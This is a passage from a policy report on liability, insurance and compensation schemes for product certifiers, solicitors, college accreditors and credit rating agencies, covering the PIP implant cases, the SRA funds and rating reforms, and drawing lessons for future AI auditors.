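The court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the final users of these devices, but it left national courts to decide whether those users could sue them directly (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*). This matters for the argument from *Caparo* that a law can widen an auditor's liability by stating whom the audit protects, because Schmitt belonged to the protected group but had no automatic claim.

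The German court then ruled against the plaintiff, holding that certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland do not have to inspect products at the factory and may rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW. TÜV Rheinland said it had never found any sign of industrial silicone. Because the decision depended on what the firm had to check, it offers less protection to a certifier that ignores a clear warning.

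### The French judgments

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in November 2013. It ordered the firm to pay about 1,700 women an advance of €3,400 each while experts assessed their injuries, and TÜV Rheinland paid €5.8 million. In July 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision, finding no fault by the firm, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015). The women technically had to repay the money, although people close to TÜV Rheinland told the newspaper that the firm had not decided whether to ask for it.

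In January 2017, the Toulon court ruled against TÜV Rheinland again, in a case involving more than 20,000 women. It ordered the company to pay each woman an advance of €3,000, about €60 million in total. The following year, the Cour de cassation threw out the 2015 decision and sent that case to the appeal court in Paris.

Both appeal courts found against TÜV Rheinland in 2021. In February, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) contradicted its own 2015 decision. It upheld the €3,000 advances for over 13,000 women and rejected just over 6,200 claims for lack of evidence, DW reported. The Paris court followed in May but held the firm responsible only from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

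In May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary had been negligent. In 2024, it reaffirmed in two more PIP rulings that certifiers can be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

Courts have since begun to award larger sums to individual women. In February 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, their lawyers told Reuters (*Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). On 29 January 2026, the Toulon court ordered final payments of €6,000 to €47,000 each to 371 women, 341 of them British, according to the news agency EFE. The women's lawyer expected a series of similar decisions over the next two years. If all 13,000 women who won at Aix in 2021 received the €16,555 average, the total would be about €215 million, though 13 awards are a small sample.

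### Why the same audits led to opposite results

French and German judges applied the same EU rule but disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had evidence of a problem.

The French courts found evidence of the fraud in PIP's purchase records. PIP bought none of the approved Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. It had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but had not added fake purchases of Nusil gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited in November 2004 and checked the purchasing department. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

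TÜV Rheinland argued the comparison was much harder than it looked. PIP bought several gels from Nusil and made several types of implant, so an auditor would have had to identify the relevant orders, work out how much gel the implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled deliveries. It said an auditor should make the comparison only if something else had raised suspicion. It also said the reported rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was about 0.04%, in line with other makers' implants.

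The Cour de cassation accepted the appeal court's view that a year of production with no gel purchases was an obvious anomaly. This is the stronger argument for 2004, because an auditor who sees no orders doesn't need a precise calculation to notice the problem. TÜV Rheinland's objection would be stronger if PIP had bought 80% of the gel it needed.

The purchase records also helped the women prove causation. Because PIP hid the gel only for announced audits, the courts concluded that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. Auditors could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

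In the Paris case, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the auditors had also found serious and repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. The subsidiary's auditors played down those problems, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company.

French law also made it easier to sue. Under the French civil code, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, so the women did not have to show that TÜV Rheinland had produced its reports for them. Even distributors could claim for lost business, which put them in a much better position than the lender in *Ultramares*. The Cour de cassation extended this right to people and distributors outside the EU, because the CE mark had given them confidence in the implants too. It also allowed compensation for anxiety, so a woman could claim even if her implants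 had not ruptured.

The date from which TÜV Rheinland is liable is still unsettled. The Aix court made it pay for implants sold from April 2001, although PIP did not switch gels until late 2002 and the court found that TÜV Rheinland missed the warning at its November 2004 audit. The Paris court set the date at September 2006, although it accepted that the 2004 records already showed the problem. The Cour de cassation found that each court had contradicted itself. It sent the Aix case to an appeal court in Lyon to reconsider the damages, but left the finding of negligence in place. A woman who received her implants in 2003 may therefore have a much weaker claim than one who received them in 2005, even if the gel is the same.

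An AI certifier could face a similar dispute. Suppose a developer promises to run safety tests on every new version of a face-recognition system. It releases four versions in a year, but its computing records show that it ran no tests. A certifier that saw those records and renewed the certificate would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland in 2004. If the developer had also forged the test records, the certifier would have a better defence.

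### What certifiers must insure

The EU's old rules on medical devices required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state assumed their liability or did the inspections itself. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which replaced those rules, has more detailed insurance requirements, while the AI Act has only a general one. Many certifiers follow two international standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 17065, which accreditation bodies use to decide whether a certifier is competent.

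| Rule | Who it covers | Financial cover required |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, Annex VII | Notified bodies for medical devices | Liability insurance "commensurate with the risk profile of the devices" and suited to the amount and location of the work |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies for high-risk AI | "Appropriate liability insurance for their conformity assessment activities" |
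| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems, including AI management systems | An assessment of the risks, and "adequate arrangements (e.g. insurance or reserves)" |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | "Adequate arrangements (e.g. insurance or reserves)" |

None of these laws sets a minimum amount of insurance. The Medical Device Regulation comes closest, because an authority could reject a policy for a certifier of heart valves that it would accept for a certifier of bandages. It also requires the insurance to cover cases where a certifier has to suspend, restrict or withdraw certificates. Under the AI Act, national authorities have to decide what counts as "appropriate" insurance, so two countries could accept very different policies for the same work.

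Even a policy that looks large can cover only a small part of a loss like PIP's. If a certifier has €5 million of cover a year and its insurer treats all claims from one missed check as a single claim, 13,000 women would receive about €385 each, roughly an eighth of the advance that the French courts ordered.

The ISO standards allow even weaker protection in the form of reserves, which are the certifier's own money. If the certifier goes bankrupt, its other creditors can usually claim the reserves unless it has placed them in a trust or a similar arrangement. It could also lose them in a bad year, shortly before it needs them to pay victims.

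None of the four rules gives an injured person a new right to compensation from the certifier either. French law lets victims claim directly from a wrongdoer's liability insurer, but they must still prove that the wrongdoer is liable. An identical policy could therefore compensate a woman in France but not Schmitt. *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (Van Leeuwen, 2017) treats the PIP cases as evidence of how hard it is to connect the EU's system for approving products with liability for defective ones.

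Clearer audit duties can help victims even without a new right to sue. Under the Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies must make a surprise visit to a manufacturer at least once every five years. If a certifier never made one, a claimant could point to the breach of an explicit rule without first having to find a warning sign that the certifier missed. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a certified developer's quality system but sets no schedule for surprise visits. Claims against AI certifiers may therefore depend, as the PIP cases did, on whether the auditor had seen enough to become suspicious.

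### The limited role of certifiers under the AI Act

Article 31 will protect fewer people than its wording suggests, because the AI Act does not require an outside certifier for most high-risk systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan can assess its own compliance. If it does so carelessly, people harmed by the software have no notified body to sue and no certifier's insurance to claim on.

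Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their developers may assess their own systems if they fully apply suitable European standards, but otherwise need a notified body. For AI in products that already need outside approval, the check is part of that approval. The stroke-detection system in the earlier American example would normally go to a medical-device notified body, which must already meet the stricter insurance rule.

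EU countries have been able to designate notified bodies under the AI Act since August 2025, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules that would bring these certifiers most of their work. The rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and biometrics, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Insurers will therefore have to price the certifiers' first policies with almost no record of claims.

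## Fee-funded compensation for clients of solicitors and private colleges

The women with PIP implants had to find a defendant or an insurer that could pay them. Some industries have instead spread such losses by charging every firm or customer a fee. Solicitors in England and Wales, the lawyers who handle most house sales, wills and everyday disputes, have relied on three schemes that share losses. California runs a fund for students at private colleges.

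| Scheme | Who contributes | What triggers payment | Recovery from the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Indemnity Fund, 1987–2000 | Every law firm | A firm's legal liability for its work | The firm pays the first part of a claim and may pay higher contributions later. |
| Assigned Risks Pool, 2000–2013 | Firms without ordinary insurance, with commercial insurers paying any shortfall | The legal liability of one of those firms | The pool can reclaim the firm's share of a claim, if the firm has any money. |
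| Solicitors Compensation Fund | Every solicitor and law firm | Theft of client money, or failure to account for it | The fund can claim on the solicitor's assets and sometimes on the firm's insurance. |
| Student Tuition Recovery Fund | Students, through a levy on tuition | Mainly the closure of an approved college | The state takes over the student's claim against the college. |

### A mutual for every solicitor

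Until 1976, solicitors could practise without insurance. The Law Society, their professional body, then arranged one compulsory policy for all of them with a group of insurers. The insurers lost money on it. Claims for each year from 1981 to 1986 were at least 150% of premiums, according to Charles River Associates' *Review of SRA client financial protection arrangements* (2010), a study for the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which now regulates the profession. At the 1986 renewal, the brokers could arrange the full cover only by adding two foreign insurers. The Law Society feared it would soon be unable to buy cover at all, so in September 1987 it set up the Solicitors Indemnity Fund, a mutual that every firm had to join.

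The fund covered the first £1 million of each claim. A firm's contribution depended mainly on its fee income per partner, with adjustments for staffing, past claims and low-risk work. The fund had no shareholders to pay and spent little on management, but solicitors would have to make up any shortfall because there was no shareholders' capital to cover losses from a mistake.

In 1996, the fund's managers expected a deficit of £36 million for the seven years up to 1993/94. By December they had raised the estimate to £248 million, and including two more recent years brought the total to £454 million. Verkaik and other writers in the Law Gazette explained in 1997 that house prices had risen and then collapsed, and mortgage lenders had claimed against the solicitors who handled the sales. If property claims had grown only as fast as solicitors' fees, the fund would have had no deficit for the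 seven earlier years.

The fund had also underestimated what existing claims would cost. Its staff worked out the probable maximum loss on each claim, then assumed that the unpaid amounts would settle for 20% to 30% less. They later decided they could justify a discount of at most 10%. Cutting the discount from 25% to 10% adds £150 million to the expected bill on £1 billion of possible losses. Regular checks by independent actuaries might have exposed the problem earlier, but the fund had not obtained them.

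Reinsurance would have limited the damage. The fund had bought some between 1987 and 1990, but the reinsurers paid out more than they received, and the fund could not buy the same protection again until 1996.

Solicitors agreed to pay £76 million in the first year and £65 million in each of the next six. Many claims then settled for less than expected, and the final cost was £180 million, almost as much as a normal year's contributions. Some of the solicitors who paid had not caused the losses. Someone who became a partner in 1998 had to help pay for mistakes made years earlier, while a partner who retired in 1995 could avoid the extra charge.

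### Who subsidised whom

Large firms complained that they were paying for other people's mistakes. Charles River Associates compared each group's share of contributions with its share of claims by value:

| Period | Firms with one or two partners: contributions | Their claims | Firms with more than ten partners: contributions | Their claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | 20% | 37% | 37% | 23% |
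| 1995–2000 | 27% | 38% | 32% | 27% |

If contributions had matched claims, the smallest firms would have paid almost twice as much in the first period and the largest firms over a third less. The gap narrowed later but did not close.

These figures show that large firms subsidised small ones, but not necessarily that careful firms subsidised careless ones. Many small firms were careful, and they too were overpaying if their contributions reflected the average small firm's claims. The head of a group that reviewed the fund wrote in the Law Gazette that it was too lenient with firms that had poor claims records, which left less money for discounts to firms with good ones. The fund also had to cover every solicitor, so it could not refuse firms with terrible records.

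City firms, which serve large companies from London's financial district, were among the loudest critics. The chairman of their local law society complained in The Independent's *Law* that some firms paid more than £1 million for £1 million of cover. This comparison made the fund sound worse than it was, because the £1 million limit applied to each claim and a firm could have several claims in a year.

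When the fund did try to charge careless firms more, it used a crude formula based on the size of past claims, so it could not tell a careful firm that had made one expensive mistake from a careless one. Peter Watson-Lee's firm, in business since 1908, had no known claims until it missed a diary date in 1991. The fund settled the resulting claim for £230,932. Five years later it changed its rules, looked back at claims from 1989 to 1992, and raised the firm's contributions by 75% for three years, which cost the firm about £54,000 extra. The commercial insurers who sold the firm additional cover considered it a good risk and had cut their price.

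Small firms were angry as well. Gray, who practised alone in London, wrote that her contribution had more than doubled in 1997 to over 12% of her gross fees. That contribution did not yet include anything towards the deficit.

### From the mutual to commercial insurers

Most members of the review group still preferred a mutual, provided that it charged commercial rates and stopped the subsidies. The evidence they received suggested that this would be cheapest for the profession as a whole. Fanning reported in *Divided market* that solicitors instead voted overwhelmingly to end the fund's monopoly. From September 2000, each firm had to buy a policy that met minimum terms but could choose among approved insurers.

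The change caused a rush of claims. Firms reported 36,000 possible claims for the fund's last year, three times the number expected. The fund closed more than 30,000 of these within a year without paying anything. Firms had good reason to report even weak claims, because the fund would deal with any claim reported before the deadline.

Commercial insurance cost solicitors about 1.4% of their gross fees, compared with 3% under the mutual, according to SRA (2010), a summary of the Charles River review. The switch to commercial insurance may not explain all of the saving, since the mutual had to pay claims from the property crash of the early 1990s.

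Barristers, who mainly argue cases in court, had a better experience with a mutual, which they set up because insurers were sending them quotes only a day before their old policies expired. Bar Mutual has covered all self-employed barristers since April 1988, and the barristers' magazine Counsel reports that it has met its goals. It may have had an easier task. Charles River Associates thought a single shared policy works best for a small profession whose members are fairly alike, while solicitors' firms ranged from one partner to more than 80.

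The solicitors' mutual still pays some old claims, as well as claims against firms that closed more than six years ago. It had 60 open cases and £30.7 million of investments in October 2024, according to the SRA's *Solicitors Indemnity Fund Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

### Firms that insurers refused

Unlike the mutual, commercial insurers could reject a firm. The Law Society did not want insurers to decide who could practise law, so the new system included an Assigned Risks Pool for the firms they rejected. The pool also covered claims against firms that had failed to arrange insurance.

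Most firms in the pool owed a premium of 27.5% of their gross fees. A firm that billed £200,000 a year would owe £55,000, compared with £2,800 at the profession's average rate. The high price encouraged firms to find ordinary insurance, but some couldn't pay the pool's premium. When claims exceeded premiums, the approved insurers covered the difference in proportion to their market shares. They could pass that cost on to other solicitors through higher premiums, so careful firms could end up subsidising risky ones again.

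For several years the pool held only 50 to 70 firms. After house prices fell again, the number rose to 263 in 2008/09 and 320 the following year. In 2008/09, its firms made up about 2.4% of the profession but generated £43 million in claims, equal to 19% of what all solicitors paid for compulsory insurance. Over the pool's first ten years, claims averaged about eight times premiums.

By 2010, only 61 firms had returned to the ordinary market and stayed in business. More than half of the firms that survived their first year outside the pool later closed or had the SRA step in. But shutting every firm as soon as it entered would have saved little, because 91% of the claims in 2008/09 came from work that firms had done before they joined, and the pool would have had to pay those anyway. The other 9% came to £3.7 million. At most 26 firms returned to the ordinary market that year, so giving firms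 a second chance cost at least £140,000 for each one that succeeded.

The pool also helped banks more than its purpose suggests. Charles River Associates estimated from claimants' names that mortgage lenders accounted for over two-thirds of claims by value from 2005 onwards. Unlike most home buyers, lenders use solicitors constantly and could have checked a firm's insurance themselves.

Insurers had a reason not to report firms they suspected of dishonesty. If the SRA shut a firm during the policy year, its current insurer had to cover later claims for six years, perhaps without receiving another premium. The insurer could instead say nothing until the policy ended and then refuse to renew it, which left those claims to the pool, where the insurer would pay only its market share. Charles River Associates estimated that this cost the pool £3.7 million in 2008/09. A mutual has a stronger incentive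 to report dishonest members, because it cannot pass them on to anyone else.

Chartered accountants had a similar pool with much better results. Although there were about as many accountancy firms as solicitors' firms, the pool never held more than about 15, and premiums usually exceeded claims. As of 1997, accountancy firms that no insurer would take had to leave the pool after two years and effectively stop trading. Insurers complained that the SRA let solicitors' firms continue when it should have closed them.

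The SRA said it was changing the solicitors' pool because some firms stayed in it too long and its cost to insurers kept rising. The pool closed in September 2013. After that, a firm that could not renew its insurance received a three-month extension from its existing insurer, according to Insurance Post's *Chartis responds to SRA decision to scrap the ARP in 2013*. The number of firms applying to the pool had already fallen from 411 in 2010 to 28 at the start of its final year, according to Legal Futures' *Relief for solicitors’ wallets as small number of firms apply to enter*.

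Closing the pool left a gap in protection for clients of uninsured firms, which the Solicitors Compensation Fund partly filled. Legal Futures' *Compensation fund faces £2.5m bill for uninsured law firms* reported that the SRA expected the fund to pay up to £2.5 million for such claims in one year. At that point, the fund had paid only one such claim, for £750.

### Stolen client money

Solicitors often hold large sums for clients, such as the money for a house purchase. If one partner steals it, the firm's insurance covers the innocent partners' liability. But the insurance doesn't cover theft by a solicitor who practises alone, or by all the partners together. The Compensation Fund exists mainly for these cases. It pays people whose solicitor stole their money or failed to account for it, whether or not a court has held anyone liable.

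The fund pays only private individuals and small businesses, charities and trusts, currently up to £500,000 per claim. Nobody has a legal right to a payment. The SRA decides each case at its discretion and may pay less than the full loss, for example if the client was partly to blame or could recover the money from an insurer. This discretion helps the fund stay solvent, but it means clients cannot be sure they will be compensated.

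A yearly levy pays for the fund. Until now, individual solicitors have provided half of it and firms the other half, with each person and each firm paying a flat amount:

| Practice year | Each solicitor | Each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | £30 | £660 |
| 2024/25 | £90 | £2,220 |
| 2025/26 | £70 | £1,950 |
| 2026/27, as first proposed | £120 | £3,600 |

The levy roughly tripled in 2024 after several firms collapsed. The largest was Axiom Ince, which the SRA shut in October 2023 after client money went missing. The fund had £18 million in reserve (New Law Journal's *Solicitors braced for one-off levy* (2023)), but Axiom Ince clients alone claimed £33 million (Legal Futures' *Axiom Ince*). Spending rose from £22.4 million in 2021/22 to £64.9 million in 2022/23, when the SRA stepped in at 65 practices (New Law Journal's *Anger as compensation levy triples* (2024)).

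The SRA could have protected the fund by limiting its total payments for Axiom Ince to £5 million. Under that limit, clients would have received about 15p for each pound they lost if all £33 million of claims had been valid. The SRA chose not to apply the limit, which it had introduced with failed investment schemes in mind. It considered an emergency levy but waited for the next annual one. Any money it recovers from Axiom Ince's frozen assets or insurance will go back into the fund.

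In November 2024 the SRA asked solicitors whether it should drop the £5 million limit, exclude some types of claim and charge firms different amounts. It also proposed collecting 70% of the levy from individuals and 30% from firms. Only 15% of respondents supported the new split, and the SRA abandoned it, according to Legal Futures' *SRA decides against changing who pays for compensation fund*.

After the collapse of PM Law Group, claims from its clients had passed £20 million by April 2026. The Solicitors Regulation Authority said its compensation fund needed £46.3 million for 2026/27, up from £26 million a year earlier (Solicitor News). At the proposed contribution rates, a firm with three solicitors would have paid £1,320 per solicitor, or £3,960 in total, while a firm with 300 would have paid £132 per solicitor.

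The SRA has confirmed the 70/30 split, and the Law Gazette reports that firms with 29 or fewer solicitors will pay less than under the old equal split. If the fund still needs the same total, the new rates would be about £168 per solicitor and £2,160 per firm, which would reduce the three-solicitor firm's bill to about £2,664. The Law Society preferred to keep the equal split. Legal Futures' *SRA urged to consider fee reductions for legal aid firms* reports that the Society accepted the levy had to rise in 2026/27 but asked for a thorough review of how the fund raises money.

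The new split helps small firms, but a firm with excellent controls over client money still pays as much as a careless firm of the same size. The SRA has asked for views on linking the levy to a firm's size or risk, but a risk-based levy would require a reliable way to identify risky firms before they failed. A fund for AI auditors would face the same difficulty when setting contributions.

The SRA has also looked for ways to prevent losses. Its review of client protection began with options as radical as stopping firms from holding client money or abolishing the fund, according to Legal Futures' *SRA begins fundamental review of client protection*. The current, milder plans would change the accounting rules from 2027 and require some firms to give their two main compliance jobs to different people, according to the accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark (2026).

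### Students whose college closes

California's Student Tuition Recovery Fund is financed by the students it protects, through a levy that private colleges collect along with tuition. The Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education, the state agency that approves these colleges, runs the fund. At a rate of $2.50 per $1,000, a student on a $20,000 course pays $50. If the college closes and one student loses the full $20,000, the fund needs the levies of 400 similar students to repay it.

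To qualify, students must have lived in California or been enrolled in a residency programme there, paid tuition in advance and lost money. They normally have four years to apply. They do not have to prove that the college was negligent, or win a lawsuit against it.

State law caps the fund at $25 million. When the balance approaches that limit, BPPE can stop collecting the levy, but it must start again if the balance falls below $20 million (Public.Law's *Education Code section 94925*). BPPE has therefore changed the rate over time. It once raised the rate from $0.50 to $2.50, then cut it to zero from 1 April 2024, according to its *Student Tuition Recovery Fund Rate Change*. Nightingale College's *State-Specific Disclosures* still lists the zero rate.

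Students who enrol while the rate is zero have the same protection as everyone else, so earlier students slightly subsidise later ones. Someone who started a $20,000 course in March 2024 paid $50, while a classmate who enrolled in April paid nothing. The ceiling stops the agency from collecting money it may never need, but it also limits what the fund can pay after a large failure. If a college closed and 5,000 students each lost $20,000, the total would be $100 million, four times the most the fund can hold.

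A large failure came in April 2015, when the for-profit chain Corinthian Colleges suddenly closed. Its California campuses included Everest, WyoTech and Heald colleges. The levy was zero around that time, according to BPPE's *Amount of STRF Assessment* (May 2015).

Payment was slow for many students. In May 2016, more than a year after the closure, BPPE was still processing 143 claims from Corinthian students, according to its *Active Student Tuition Recovery Fund Claims as of May 16, 2016* (2016). It was waiting for more information from 118 of them, and only 18 claims had reached the state office that makes payments. Students did not have to prove fault, but they still needed paperwork, and records may be hard to get from a college that no longer exists.

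From January 2017, California widened eligibility to include students at any of Corinthian's California campuses who were enrolled on 20 June 2014 or had withdrawn within 120 days of that date (BPPE's *Corinthian Colleges Student Guide*). This could help people who had left before the final closure.

When the fund pays a student, the student transfers to the state the right to reclaim that money from the college. The right may be worth little, because a college that closes suddenly has often run out of money.

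Accreditation did not prevent these losses. An accreditor is an outside organisation that checks whether a college meets standards for teaching and management, so its role is similar to an AI auditor's. Heald closed even though WSCUC had accredited it. In *Changes to Heald College Student Tuition Recovery Fund Eligibility Parameters* (2017), WSCUC told former students to apply to the state fund.

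The accreditor doesn't contribute to that fund or repay it after a college fails. A student can therefore be compensated without showing that the accreditor made a mistake, which makes the claim much simpler than those in the PIP cases. But the accreditor's costs are the same whether it checked the college carefully or missed obvious warnings, so the fund gives it no financial reason to improve its checks.

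## Escrowed fees and insured opinions for credit raters and company auditors

Like the accreditors of failed colleges, credit rating agencies had little money at stake in their mistakes before the 2008 financial crisis. They kept their fees even when their ratings proved badly wrong. Reformers have since proposed putting those fees at risk. A proposal for company audits goes further by having an insurer hire the auditor and cover investors' losses.

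### How payment distorted ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The top rating is AAA. The company or bank selling the debt usually pays for the rating, and investors can read it free. The rating agencies Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate the business.

Before the crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each bundle into layers called tranches. Suppose $100 million of loans supports a senior tranche of $80 million and a junior tranche of $20 million. The junior investors bear the first $20 million of losses, so the senior tranche is safer and pays less interest. The bank therefore wants the senior tranche to be as large as possible, but it needs a rating agency to rate that tranche AAA.

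*Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) describes several studies of the rating agencies' conduct. In one, Griffin and Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt divided into tranches. The agencies often adjusted the results of their own models, and 84% of the adjustments were in the bank's favour. Only 1.3% of the AAA-rated CDOs met the agency's own published standard for AAA. CDOs with larger adjustments also tended to have more downgrades later.

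Those figures show that the ratings were too high, but not that fees were the reason. Two other studies offer stronger evidence that fees mattered. He, Qian and Strahan compared mortgage securities from large issuers, which gave the agencies more business, with those from small issuers. By April 2009, the large issuers' securities had lost significantly more value, including those rated AAA. Becker and Milbourn studied the rise of Fitch, whose share of US ratings grew from a low of 20% in 2000 to 45% in 2006. As issuers gained a third agency to choose from, ratings became more generous. The agencies might have honestly missed extra risk in large issuers' loans, but that would not explain why competition pushed ratings up.

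The agencies also relied on loan data they did not check. Banks hired specialist firms to inspect samples of the loans, but the samples shrank. The head of one such firm, Clayton Holdings, said a bank might have asked it to review 25% to 40% of a bundle early in the decade, compared with about 10% in 2006. The president of a rival firm said buyers who planned to keep the loans had 50% to 100% of them checked.

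Issuers also paid for ratings that held up well, so issuer payment cannot fully explain the inaccurate ones. Moody's reported a sharp fall in the accuracy of its ratings of bundled debt in 2007, which it traced mainly to subprime home loans and CDOs. Its accuracy in most other categories barely changed.

### Why reputation failed for new products

John Patrick Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, argues that the risk of losing customers' trust does little to deter agencies from issuing bad ratings on new products. An agency that has never rated a product has no reputation for rating it well, so it has little to lose by rating it badly. Its reputation in ordinary bonds might suffer, but a large enough new market would make up for that.

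The agency could instead wait until it had learned to rate the product properly, but it would give up fees in the meantime and might let a rival become established. Hunt calculated a break-even point of about seven years, using Moody's cost of capital and assuming the same yearly income whether the agency started now or later. If bad ratings took longer than that to come to light, the agency would earn more by starting at once, even if it lost all its business in that product when they did.

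Most AI audits involve new products, and policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026) that AI auditors would repeat the credit rating agencies' mistakes. If an analyst refused to give a bundle of loans an AAA rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies would have lost market share immediately by refusing the work, while the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects government-licensed IVOs to compete in the same way, by applying the minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as possible. He also says some buyers of AI systems may prefer a lenient IVO, because other people would bear much of the harm.

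Fathom, the non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), offers a partial answer in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026). The government would set the safety outcomes that IVOs must verify, and licensed IVOs would have protections against conflicts of interest. Fathom criticises an OpenAI proposal that would let developers retain their own auditors without those protections. It also wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better.

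A 2006 US law barred the regulator from controlling the substance of credit ratings, a weakness that government standards would fix. But the rating agencies already had published standards for AAA ratings and ignored them in almost every CDO that Griffin and Tang studied. A standard would restrain an IVO only if somebody regularly checked the IVO's work. Fathom's compulsory tier would stop developers from avoiding an audit, but they could still look for the most lenient auditor unless someone else chose the auditor.

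Congress considered taking that choice away from debt issuers. The Franken Amendment of 2010 would have had a government agent choose the first agency to rate each bundle of debt, leaving the issuer free to hire a second. Congress instead ordered a study and gave the regulator power to adopt such a system later. Rhee (2014), in *On Duopoly*, objects that the agent would decide each agency's market share. Scholl is concerned that if IVOs were assigned at random, an IVO would gain no extra work by developing better tests.

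### One fee under four arrangements

Hunt would make a rating agency give up its profits on a new type of product if its ratings of that product proved poor, unless it had warned investors at the time that the ratings were of low quality. The proposal would not change how agencies are chosen.

Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson proposed in 2010 that issuers pay rating agencies in the debt the agencies rate. An agency that overrated a security would then own some of it and share the loss.

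Suppose an agency charges $500,000 to rate a $500 million bundle of loans. The fee is 0.1% of the bundle's value, within the 0.07% to 0.12% range that Hunt reports for such products. The work costs the agency $200,000. The table compares an ordinary fee with three arrangements that put the fee at risk.

| How the agency is paid | Profit if the rating is sound | Result if the rating is poor |
|---|---|---|
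| Ordinary fee | $300,000 | $300,000 profit |
| Whole fee in escrow, forfeited for a poor rating | $300,000, received years later | $200,000 loss |
| Hunt's return of profits | $300,000 | No profit or loss |
| Debt that falls to 80% of its price | $300,000 | $200,000 profit |
| Debt that falls to 30% of its price | $300,000 | $50,000 loss |

When an honest rating would have lost the client, payment in debt deters the agency from inflating the rating only if the debt loses more than 60% of its value. Under Hunt's rule, the agency gains nothing from a poor-quality rating if the regulator always catches it. If the regulator catches only half of such ratings, the agency can expect to keep $150,000. Hunt suggests taking a multiple of the profits when enforcement is imperfect, which here would be twice the profit.

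Escrow has the largest effect in the table, but Coffee warns that holding fees until the debt matures would leave an agency short of cash. If an agency's income is steady, the amount in escrow, measured in years of revenue, equals the share of fees withheld multiplied by the number of years they are held. Holding every fee for seven years would tie up seven years' revenue. Holding a quarter of each AI audit fee for two years, as in the earlier escrow example, would tie up six months' revenue, which a small auditor might also struggle to finance.

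Coffee also objects to returning a forfeited fee to the issuer, who wanted the inflated rating. Investors deserve the money more, but it would barely help them. If the bundle lost $100 million, the entire $500,000 fee would repay half a cent of each dollar lost. Hunt accepts this limit because he wants to remove the reward for bad ratings, and he sees escrow mainly as a safeguard in case an agency cannot pay.

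Paying an agency in debt has further problems. The agency could sell the debt before anyone discovered the error. If the law made it keep the debt, it would need cash from elsewhere to pay its staff, and it might cancel out the risk by betting against the same securities. Rhee points out that an agency might also rate debt too low. If a harsh rating cut the price of sound debt to 80% of its value, a $500,000 fee would buy debt worth $625,000.

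This arrangement would be hard for AI auditors to copy because an AI system isn't a debt. The nearest equivalent might be shares in the developer, but those could rise in value when the auditor passed a dangerous product. Hunt's rule would be easier to adapt, although tying an auditor's pay to later harm could conflict with the bans on result-based pay in recent AI laws and bills.

### Telling bad luck from bad work

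Because a sound AAA security can fail and a badly rated one can survive, Hunt would judge ratings in groups, such as one agency's ratings of a particular type of CDO from 2006. A regulator would check whether defaults were concentrated among the lower ratings, and whether securities with a given rating defaulted about as often as ordinary bonds with that rating.

Suppose an agency gives 1,000 new securities a BBB rating, several steps below AAA. An S&P executive told Congress that about 2.5% to 3% of BBB corporate bonds default within five years. At 2.5%, the agency should expect 25 defaults. If the securities fail independently, the number will usually fall between 15 and 35. The agency could reasonably blame luck for 30 defaults, but not for 80.

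The test works less well for the safest ratings. Hunt gives an illustrative default rate of 0.01% a year for AAA bonds, which means an average of one default every ten years in a group of 1,000. In any single year, there is almost a 10% chance of at least one default, and a single default would make the group look ten times as risky as it is. AI catastrophes would pose the same problem, since they may be too rare to show which auditors are careful. Frequent errors, such as a medical system's missed diagnoses, would give a regulator more data for judging auditors.

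Securities in a group may also fail together. A nationwide fall in house prices could cause 80 defaults even if the agency had done careful work. Hunt's rule would still make the agency give up its profits, because he wanted to avoid arguments about whether it had acted reasonably. His test can therefore rule out random bad luck, but it cannot show whether a competent agency should have foreseen the crash.

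The agency could also try to hide poor ratings by combining them with good ones, so Hunt would have the regulator define the groups of ratings in advance. Someone would still have to choose how much error to allow. Hunt suggests using the record of ordinary bond ratings as a benchmark, but acknowledges that this may be too strict for new products. AI auditors don't have decades of comparable data on how often approved systems go wrong.

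Rhee proposes that each rating agency pay perhaps 5% of its revenue into a pool, and that every few years the agency with the most accurate ratings take all of it. If three agencies had revenues of $2 billion, $2 billion and $800 million over the period, the pool would hold $240 million. A house-price crash would hurt all three records, so comparing the agencies with each other would cancel out much of the bad luck. But if they all used the same flawed model, the least inaccurate agency would still collect the pool.

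### The raters' refusal in July 2010

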